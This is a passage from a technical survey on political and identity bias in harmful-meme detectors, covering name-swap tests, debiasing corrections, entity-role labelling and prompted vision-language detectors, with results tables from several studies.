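The operator can also leave the detector unchanged and score several versions of each new meme. The system replaces the politician in the meme with each politician on a fixed list of comparable ones, runs the detector on every version, and averages the scores. If the system uses the same list for every politician on it and the editing leaves no traces, the same joke gets the same average whichever of them it was originally about.

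Averaging a meme's scores across different names gives every version the same score, but that score can still be wrong. In the invented name-swap example, a harmless joke scored 0.82 with politician A and 0.28 with politician B. The average is 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag the joke about either politician. The operator has to use labelled memes to choose a new threshold for the averaged scores.

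Averaging over ten politicians means running the detector ten times and making nine edited copies of each meme, with the faces changed too. An operator might save money by averaging only for flagged memes, but this would not catch attacks on B that the detector missed. If the scores vary widely from one politician to another, the system can send the meme to a moderator. For some memes the label should depend on the name, and averaging would hide a real difference.

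### Finding the words and objects that mislead a model

Studies of misogynous memes have tested related corrections on MAMI. Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizing misogynous memes*, began by estimating which words and objects could bias a detector. For each element e, they calculated

S(e) = average over memes containing e of [P(misogynous | all elements) − P(misogynous | all elements except e)]

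The score runs from −1 to 1 and uses probabilities from naive Bayes, which treats the elements of a meme as independent once the label is known. "Dishwasher" scored 0.342 as a word and 0.361 as an object in the picture, while "memeshappen", a trace of a meme website, scored −0.303. A simple ratio of frequencies is less useful, because it is infinite for a word such as "saber", which appeared in one misogynous meme and no others. An auditor could calculate the same score for politicians' names, although it describes the training data and not the behaviour of a particular detector.

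Rizzi and colleagues then assembled a test set of 140 memes, half of them misogynous, that contained these elements. One of the harmless memes was a joke about using a dishwasher wrongly. They scored each detector by averaging its AUC on the ordinary MAMI test and its AUC on the special test. The special-test AUC is the average of the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs across the elements.

Their correction searches for training settings, such as the learning rate and hidden layer size, that give the highest combined score. It leaves the memes and the loss unchanged. Each search takes roughly 40 to 50 trial training runs.

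| Detector | Ordinary test, before and after | Special test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image tags | 0.786, 0.808 | 0.657, 0.719 |
| Text and image caption | 0.757, 0.780 | 0.762, 0.793 |
| VisualBERT | 0.773, 0.773 | 0.617, 0.617 |

Only the improvement for the detector with captions was statistically significant. VisualBERT, which had the lowest score on the special test, didn't change, because the search returned its original settings. For the detector with captions, the correction moved the predicted probability in the right direction for 86 of the 140 memes (61%), compared with about half expected by chance. The shift was larger than 10 percentage points for only 36 of them.

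The team used most of the special memes to search for the best settings and tested on the rest, so the same words and objects appeared in both sets. The results don't show whether the correction would work for an element the team had not identified. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for one insult doesn't extend to its synonyms. A politician's nicknames would pose the same problem.

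Almost none of these elements is a named entity. Apart from websites, the list of most biased words includes one brand, McDonald's, which was associated with harmless memes. The AUC for memes containing that word fell from 0.87 to 0.83 in the detector with captions. Each word had only 14 test memes, so this drop may well be due to chance.

### Correcting before or after training

Balducci and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare masking during training with two corrections at prediction time. Their detector combined five simple classifiers, including a decision tree and a small neural network.

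Their masking depends on the label. If a word is associated with misogyny, they replace it with a marker in misogynous training memes and leave it in the others. They treat words associated with harmless memes the opposite way. To mask an object in the picture, they set its detected probability to zero and add a feature that records the masking. An operator can't apply this rule to a new meme because its label is unknown.

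Masking politicians' names only in harmful pairs would be risky. In Ext-Harm-P, it would hide Biden's name in all 333 harmful pairs and keep it in the 47 harmless ones. During training, his name would appear only with the harmless label, and the detector could learn to miss attacks on him. A team that masks politicians' names should do so under both labels.

The class-based correction at prediction time lowers the misogyny score of any meme that contains a word or object associated with misogyny. It multiplies the score by a number below 1, and the more biased the detector, the smaller the number. If the number is 0.8 and the two class scores originally add up to 1, a meme needs an original misogyny score above 0.56, instead of 0.50, to be classified as misogynous. The element-based correction instead lowers the contribution of each of the five classifiers according to its bias on that word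 or object.

| Method | AUC on the ordinary test | AUC on the special test |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.779 | 0.799 |
| Masking in training | 0.765 | 0.819 |
| Class-based correction | 0.773 | 0.815 |
| Element-based correction | 0.772 | 0.810 |

All three methods raised scores by one or two points on the special test and lowered them by about one point on the ordinary test. For detectors that used only the picture, both corrections at prediction time slightly lowered the special-test score, from 0.609 to 0.597 and 0.593. Masking raised it to 0.622 but lowered the ordinary-test score from 0.688 to 0.663. These results give little reason to expect a correction for objects, let alone faces, to work as well as one for words.

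If the class-based correction multiplies the scores of all memes about Biden by the same number, their order stays the same. The subgroup AUC for Biden therefore can't improve, and the detector gets no better at telling attacks on him from jokes. The correction has the same effect as raising the threshold for memes about Biden, which reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

### Adding context to a misogyny detector

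In *Unintended Bias Detection and Mitigation in Misogynous Memes*, Kumari, Sinha and Ekbal (2024) tried to reduce the influence of single words by giving the detector more context. In their opening example, a detector wrongly flags a harmless meme containing "dishwasher" but not the same meme with "pot" in its place. They chose 50 such identity terms, including "woman", "kitchen" and "feminist", by combining word frequencies with estimates of how much each word contributed to false alarms.

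Their detector adds two parts to VisualBERT. One processes the caption with CLIP and a recurrent network, which keeps track of word order. The other uses software that lists relations between objects in the picture, such as a woman holding a cup, and gives more weight to those that best match the caption. An added contrastive loss term brings the two descriptions of the same meme closer together and pushes descriptions of different memes apart.

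Kumari and colleagues measured bias by how far the error rates for each term depart from the overall rates:

FPRED = sum over terms t of |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNRED = sum over terms t of |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates on the whole test set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the same rates on memes containing the term. The next table compares their VisualBERT-based baseline with the new detector.

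| Dataset | Macro-F1, before and after | FPRED, before and after | FNRED, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | 71.4, 79.6 | 11.8, 7.0 | 7.9, 3.6 |
| Hateful Memes | 67.5, 68.9 | 10.9, 8.5 | 5.7, 3.4 |
| HarMeme | 85.8, 88.8 | 16.8, 12.6 | 10.6, 9.8 |
| Memotion 2 | 51.1, 56.7 | 14.6, 17.9 | 10.8, 14.7 |

On MAMI, both bias measures fell while macro-F1 rose. If the figures are sums over 50 terms, with rates expressed from 0 to 1, the average gap in false positive rates fell from about 24 to 14 percentage points, which is still large. The drop in FNRED is uncertain because the paper's text gives the baseline as 4.33 instead of 7.89. Without the contrastive loss, FPRED was 12.1, slightly above the baseline, so the contrastive loss probably accounts for much of the improvement.

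The paper's summary measure of fairness, which it calls "equality of odds", is FPRED minus FNRED. This is misleading because equalised odds requires both gaps to be zero, while a detector with two equally large gaps would also get a perfect score of zero. On Memotion 2, a dataset of general memes labelled for offensiveness, the measure improved from 3.8 to 3.2 even though both gaps grew. Looking at the two gaps separately avoids this problem.

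The results on Hateful Memes partly concern entities, because the dataset's frequent terms include "muslims" and "women" as well as "dishwasher". HarMeme is the dataset with politicians, but Kumari and colleagues do not list the terms they used for it, so the improvement can't be attributed to names such as "Trump". Another version of VisualBERT in the same comparison did about as well without the correction, with an FPRED of 12.9 and an FNRED of only 6.7.

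The HarMeme comparison may also mix results from different datasets. Its macro-F1 scores for that version of VisualBERT (86.1) and for MOMENTA (88.3) are identical to those published in 2021 for Harm-P, the flawed dataset about US politics. The published scores on HarMeme were 80.1 and 82.8. If the figures do come from different datasets, they can't show which detector is better.

### Political bias in Hindi memes

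*Enhancing the fairness of offensive memes detection models*, by Kumari, Sinha and colleagues (2024), is the study closest to the problem of politicians' names. They built Pol_Off_Meme, a dataset of Hindi political memes, and proposed three debiasing techniques to keep majority political views from dominating and minority views from being suppressed. They measured bias by differences in false positive and false negative rates.

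Their best model improved the F1 score by 9.72% over a CLIP-based baseline, and reduced the false positive rate difference by 16% and the false negative rate difference by 14.01%. The researchers hid politicians' names and faces in the published examples to protect privacy, but they used the original images in the experiments, so the improvement didn't come from covering faces.

This is encouraging evidence that a correction can reduce both kinds of error gap in political memes without lowering the overall score. It is weaker evidence about names, because an overall gap can shrink while the gap for one politician grows, and a model that treats majority and minority views more equally may still react to a particular face. The comparison with a CLIP baseline also doesn't show how much of the higher F1 score comes from debiasing and how much from a better model. *Enhancing the fairness of offensive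 memes detection models* gives operators a reason to try debiasing, but they still need error rates and a name-swap test for each politician on their list.

### Asking about each entity separately

A team can also have the detector classify each entity separately instead of hiding the entities. HVVMemes, a dataset of about 7,000 memes built for a 2022 competition, labels every entity in a meme as a hero, villain, victim or other. The detector receives the meme and one name, and predicts that entity's role. For the meme about politicians who give government posts to relatives, it could predict "villain" for Bill Clinton and "other" for Donald Trump.

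Labeling each entity's role separately removes a fault of single labels, which train the detector to treat everyone in a harmful meme as a sign of harm. It also creates useful contrasts, because two entities in the same meme share the caption and the picture. If their roles differ, a detector that ignores the name must get at least one wrong. This approach requires one label per entity instead of one per meme, and a separate prediction for each entity.

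However, the new labels are very uneven, with about 78% of entities labelled "other". A detector that always answers "other" is right about 78% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 22% because it never finds a hero, villain or victim. The best entry in the competition reached an F1 of about 59%. A high score for "other" is weak evidence that a detector recognises attacks.

A detector can also still use the name as a shortcut, for example by answering "villain" for the most attacked politicians and "other" for everyone else. In Ext-Harm-P, where the question is whether a meme harms a given entity, a rule based on five names is right for at least 80% of the meme-entity pairs. Sharma and colleagues attribute the skew in that dataset mostly to how people behave online and to the limits of current techniques, and changing what the detector is asked doesn't change either cause.

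A tester can use the new format to check for the shortcut. On memes whose entities have different roles, the tester counts how often the detector gets every role right and compares the result with an entity-only baseline. The tester can also check how the detector handles the same politician in different roles. A detector that has learned only "Biden is a villain" will fail on memes that praise him or mention him as a bystander.

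### When hiding the entity hides the harm

The main objection to these corrections is that a detector sometimes has to identify the person a meme refers to in order to classify it correctly. Rizzi and colleagues examined the misogynous memes that at least one of their detectors missed after the correction search. About 6% referred to famous people. Some showed a man known for violence against women, and others put a famous woman's name on a picture of an animal. The text and image could each seem harmless to someone who didn't recognise the person. Those detectors still had access to the names and faces, so masking them would make such memes even harder to detect.

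Replacing the name with relevant facts about the entity partly solves this. "Head of government", "terrorist organisation" or "man convicted of assault" would keep more of the meaning than a blank. The team has to choose the facts before looking at the labels and keep them up to date. Very specific facts can still identify the entity. In memes from 2020, "US president" identifies Trump almost as clearly as his name does. Group DRO avoids losing context by leaving the name in place, but it relies on the detector to learn when the name matters.

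Corrected detectors can also lose accuracy. When Rizzi and colleagues tested an existing method that resamples the training data, the AUC of their detector with captions rose from 0.762 to 0.818 on the special test but fell from 0.757 to 0.739 on the ordinary one. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they removed misleading words from their classifier of internet discussions. A detector that stops using a shortcut loses the points the shortcut gave it on the ordinary test, so a lower score there doesn't always mean the detector got worse. The loss is more worrying if recall also falls on memes where the name doesn't predict the label.

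A correction that goes too far can make a detector miss harmful memes. Kumari and colleagues found that their detector sometimes became too conservative and classified misogynous memes as harmless. For a politician, the equivalent would be fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Readers can therefore tell whether a drop in false positives is an improvement only if the team also reports the false negative rate for the same person.

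The subgroup AUC can help a team choose between correcting the prediction and correcting the training. Suppose the detector has a subgroup AUC of 0.90 for politician A but flags too many harmless memes about A. It already usually ranks attacks above jokes, so lowering its scores for memes about A or setting a separate threshold for them may be enough. If the subgroup AUC is close to 0.50, no threshold will separate attacks from jokes, and the team has to change the training or find better examples.

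## Prompting a large model instead of training on the labels

An operator can avoid training on skewed labels by giving a general-purpose model a written definition of harm and having it classify each meme. The model never receives the labels in Ext-Harm-P, so it can't learn from them that 88% of the pairs about Joe Biden are harmful. But it may still treat names unequally because of the written instructions or because of associations from its original training data.

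The fullest test of this approach on the datasets discussed here is *Read as You See*. Its detector uses small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model describes the meme and answers separate questions about it.
2. A text-only language model combines the answers into one description.
3. The text-only model receives this description with written guidelines, reasons through them step by step and gives a label.

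### Asking about politicians by name

The method asks separate questions because models tuned for safety often write "a person" where a meme shows a particular politician or a member of a particular group. For political memes, the first question is whether the image shows any politician or celebrity. Further questions are about Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate in 2016. Others cover political parties, LGBTQ people, people of Middle Eastern descent and racial minorities.

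This is the opposite of masking. It gives the text model the context it needs to understand a political joke, but it also gives the model the name every time. The list reflects the politics of 2016 and 2020, so the detector can identify a more recent politician only through the general question. Even when a question names someone, the vision-language model can fail to recognise them. The questions for the Hateful Memes dataset ask about Anne Frank, but the model didn't recognise her in one meme, and the detector missed a joke about ash.

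Converting memes to text lets a tester swap a politician's name in the description without editing a photograph, although the swap tests only the text model. The answers to the questions about politicians could also serve as the input to an entity-only baseline.

### The gap on Harm-P

The next table compares accuracy (%) on four datasets. The first column shows a detector based on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on the dataset it is tested on. The second shows the same detector on a dataset it was not fine-tuned on, where it looks up similar memes to help classify each one. The last two columns show the prompted detector with Qwen2.5-14B as its text model.

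| Dataset | Fine-tuned on it | Fine-tuned elsewhere, with retrieval | Prompted, no guidelines | Prompted, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-P | 91.6 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| HarMeme | 88.1 | 81.9 | 59.6 | 83.6 |
| Hateful Memes | 82.1 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| MultiOFF | 71.1 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

The fine-tuned detector beats the prompted one by 26 points on Harm-P and by at most 10 on the other datasets. Three other detectors fine-tuned on Harm-P score between 90.7% and 93.8%. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with the memes themselves, scores 65.4%, the same as the best prompted detector. The fine-tuned detector also loses 24 points on Harm-P when trained on data from elsewhere, nearly twice its loss on any other dataset. The extra accuracy therefore comes from something specific to Harm-P's training data.

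*Read as You See* points to subjective labels, unclear criteria and inconsistent annotation. Inconsistent labels can't explain the gap on their own, because a trained detector can't predict random errors any better than a prompted one can. A score of 93.8% means that at most about 6% of the test labels were unpredictable, unless the detector had memorised them.

The detector had probably memorised many of the memes it was tested on. *Read as You See* lists 3,294 training and test memes for Harm-P, nearly twice the 1,715 that remained after *Unpacking Hateful Memes* removed duplicates. The split therefore almost certainly contains copies, and a detector that has memorised a copy will reproduce its label even if the label is wrong. Breiteneder and colleagues' much lower scores on the corrected Harm-P also suggest that duplicates are the main cause of the gap.

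Some of the remaining errors arise because the prompted models and the dataset define harm differently. Harm-P counts damage to a politician's public image as harm, but the models sometimes dismissed such memes as the mild ridicule that is normal in politics. They also disagreed with annotators about targets. In one meme labelled harmful to Biden, the model took the LGBTQ community to be the target and answered "harmless". The prompted detector also made the opposite error of flagging harmless memes. Its published accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it found about 68% of the harmful memes and flagged about 37% of the harmless ones.

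Names may explain another part of the gain from fine-tuning. Biden, Trump and Obama are heavily skewed in Ext-Harm-P, which extends Harm-P, so a trained detector could have used their names. On MultiOFF, which also covers US politicians, fine-tuning gains only 2 points over prompting. *Read as You See* attributes this to MultiOFF's much smaller training set of about 450 memes. An entity-only baseline on the corrected Harm-P would show how much the names help, but nobody seems to have published one.

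### Guidelines written from skewed labels

On HarMeme, the guidelines raised accuracy from 59.6% to 83.6%. On the other five datasets for which *Read as You See* reports this comparison, the gain was less than 6 points. The starting accuracy on HarMeme was unusually poor, below the 65% that always answering "harmless" would score on the test memes. The published accuracy and macro-F1 are enough to calculate how many memes of each kind the detector flagged.

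| Version | Harmful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 33 of 124 (27%) | 52 of 230 (23%) |
| With guidelines | 95 of 124 (77%) | 29 of 230 (13%) |

Without guidelines, the detector could barely tell the two classes apart. Adding guidelines lowered both error rates, so they gave the model information about which memes HarMeme's annotators considered harmful, rather than only making it stricter.

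That information came partly from the dataset. To write the guidelines, the researchers studied each dataset's definitions, annotation instructions and representative memes, summarised the patterns as rules, and refined those rules on sample memes. They also allowed exceptions that could reflect biases in the annotation. The model's weights didn't change, but the labels could still influence its answers through the people who wrote the rules.

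The HarMeme dataset tends to treat damage to Trump's public image as harm, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix, and the HarMeme guidelines reproduce much of this tendency. They list typical attacks on Trump, such as taking his controversial statements out of context to mock him, and on Biden, such as portraying him as childlike or forgetful. Under another guideline, jokes about the pandemic might be harmless if they involve no politician or celebrity. Together, these guidelines come close to the shortcut that a meme is harmful if it includes a politician and harmless otherwise.

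One meme shows how this can raise the score. Its caption imagines aliens watching "season 2020 of Earth" when Trump gets COVID-19. The model found no slurs or derogatory language, but it cited the guideline about Trump and concluded that the meme mocked his handling of the pandemic, which the caption doesn't mention. HarMeme's label is "harmful", so *Read as You See* presents the answer as a correct detection.

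An audit in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) looks for this kind of reasoning. The auditor assumes the model has described the image correctly, then asks whether at least one reasonable reader could accept the model's harmful interpretation. An interpretation that fails is called an attribution hallucination. The harmful interpretation of the aliens meme might well fail. Because the auditor judges the reasoning and not the final label, the audit can expose a bad argument even when its conclusion matches the label in a skewed dataset.

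The guidelines may also have improved accuracy on HarMeme by conveying the dataset's definition of harm, which is deliberately broad and which a model needs to know to reproduce the labels. General advice generated by GPT-4o raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by only 7.6 points and did not help another model, Mistral-12B. Specific guidance clearly mattered, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the names from that of the broader definition. The researchers also reworded, reordered and modified their guidelines, and the average gain for Qwen2.5-14B remained about 22 points, but they didn't report a version with only the politicians' names removed.

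An operator could run that experiment cheaply with two versions of the prompt. One would keep the original guidelines. The other would replace "Trump" and "Biden" with "a politician", combine their lists of typical attacks, and drop the exception for memes without politicians. If false alarms about Trump fell under the neutral rules and missed attacks did not rise, the rules that named politicians had been making the detector worse. Annotators with different political views would need to relabel the test memes, because some of those false alarms would be correct under the original labels.

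Written rules can also fail on targets they don't cover. On PrideMM, a dataset of memes about LGBTQ pride movements, the detector missed an attack on vegans because the guidelines mostly concerned LGBTQ issues. Adding a group to a prompt is much quicker than retraining a detector, but someone first has to notice that the group is missing.

### What a model already associates with a name

Neutral guidelines in a prompt don't remove associations that the model learned during training. The clearest evidence is the name-swap study by Elbouanani and colleagues, in which seven language models changed their sentiment labels when one politician's name replaced another in the same sentence. The models also treated political allies alike. Biden and Kamala Harris, for example, scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical patterns of answers. A model may therefore apply its associations with a party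 or political camp to a politician who appears in no labelled meme dataset.

Replacing the politicians with invented people made the answers more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. An operator who converts memes to text could make the same replacement in the description. The drawback, as with masking, is that some jokes depend on who the person is. The replacement also wouldn't remove every bias, since the models still rated women's names slightly more positively than men's and tended to rate Russian and other non-Western names lower.

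*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a similar political pattern in text that models generated about 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators and journalists. Conversational models wrote more positively about those left of centre. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentiment, which weakens the result because Elbouanani and colleagues found that its ratings changed with the name.

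Neither study asked models to find harmful memes. A model that writes favorably about a politician might flag more jokes about that person, or it might apply the same standard to jokes about everyone. Sentiment bias is a reason to test a prompted detector, but it doesn't predict which way the detector will err.

### Giving the model a political viewpoint

Two studies instructed models to adopt invented personas to test whether political bias affects moderation. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) assigned 60 personas to the vision-language model IDEFICS-3. The personas came from the four corners of a political map, which runs from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social questions. Each persona classified 1,000 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. Average agreement (kappa)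 was 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between personas from different corners, so a persona's politics made almost no difference to how it classified the memes.

IDEFICS-3 was 90.8% accurate on those memes but only about 61% accurate on 458 unseen test memes in the later study. Its training data may therefore have included the first set of memes and their labels, which would have left little room for the personas to change its answers. But agreement was just as uniform when the researchers repeated the first experiment on the Hateful Memes test set, at 0.831 within corners and 0.828 between them.

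The later study, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), used six models and more extreme personas. The best vision-language model's accuracy on memes again changed little, from 72.1% without a persona to an average of 71.0% with one. However, the share of memes it flagged ranged from 45% with right-libertarian personas to 53% with left-libertarian ones. Overall accuracy did not reflect this difference because the extra flags included both correct detections and false alarms.

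The effect was much stronger on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Annotators had labelled all of these posts hateful, and the next table shows the share that the text model Llama-3.1-70B flagged.

| Group attacked | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

When given a left-wing or right-wing persona, the model caught more attacks on that persona's own side. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts when given a left-wing persona, whichever side the post attacked. A larger model may follow the political implications of a prompt more closely, although a second large model, from another family, showed the own-side pattern more weakly.

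These results show that a short instruction can change whose attackers a model catches while barely changing its accuracy on a general benchmark. Operators should therefore keep political roles out of the prompt and measure errors for opposing parties whenever they change its wording. The results concern text about groups, with the viewpoint set by the prompt, so they don't show which side a model favours without a persona or how it treats a named politician in a meme.

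### Weaknesses by type of target

*AdamMeme* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 vision-language models explain what makes a meme harmful. Other models sorted the memes into categories such as race, religion and politics, and scored each explanation from 1 to 10. The system then rewrote the captions to make the memes harder to interpret, while keeping the picture and the harmful message.

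GPT-4o failed on 0.4% of the political memes and 2.2% of memes overall. Doubao-Pro failed on 52% of the political memes and 39% of those about race. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, did worse on memes about race, failing on 20% of them and 10% of the political ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that handles one kind of target well will do as well on the others.

*AdamMeme* can't reveal a name shortcut, because its political category combines all politicians and the test leaves out memes that the sorting models label as harmless. A model that treated every meme about Trump as an attack could still score well if its explanations of the real attacks were good.

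Evidence from another task is mixed. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked language models to score whether a system had correctly matched records in two databases. In six of nine combinations of model and prompt, hiding the names in biomedical records lowered more than 60% of the scores by over 2 points out of 10. Scores for general subjects, such as films, stayed stable. A medical term is also legitimate evidence that two records match, so the result only weakly supports the idea that models overuse politicians' names.

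### Testing a prompted detector

No published study appears to have swapped politicians in memes and measured how a current vision-language model's harm label changes. The nearest work is *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, whose dataset describes small edits that would reverse a meme's label. In one meme, someone rips up a study guide after failing a test. Changing "study guide" to "Quran" turns a harmless joke into an attack on a religion, so the model's answer should change too. In another, Trump has blank white eyes that make him look possessed, and giving him normal eyes would make the meme harmless.

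The edit to Trump's eyes is especially useful because it changes the label while keeping him in the picture. A model that flags only the original has detected how the meme portrays him, while one that flags both versions may be relying on his presence. Combining such edits with a swap to another politician could test whether the model gives the same portrayal the same label for both people.

The operator should otherwise give a prompted detector the same acceptance test as a trained one, and should freeze the model version and the full prompt before the test. If a provider updates the model or a moderator adds a rule about one politician, the earlier results may no longer hold, even without any retraining on memes.
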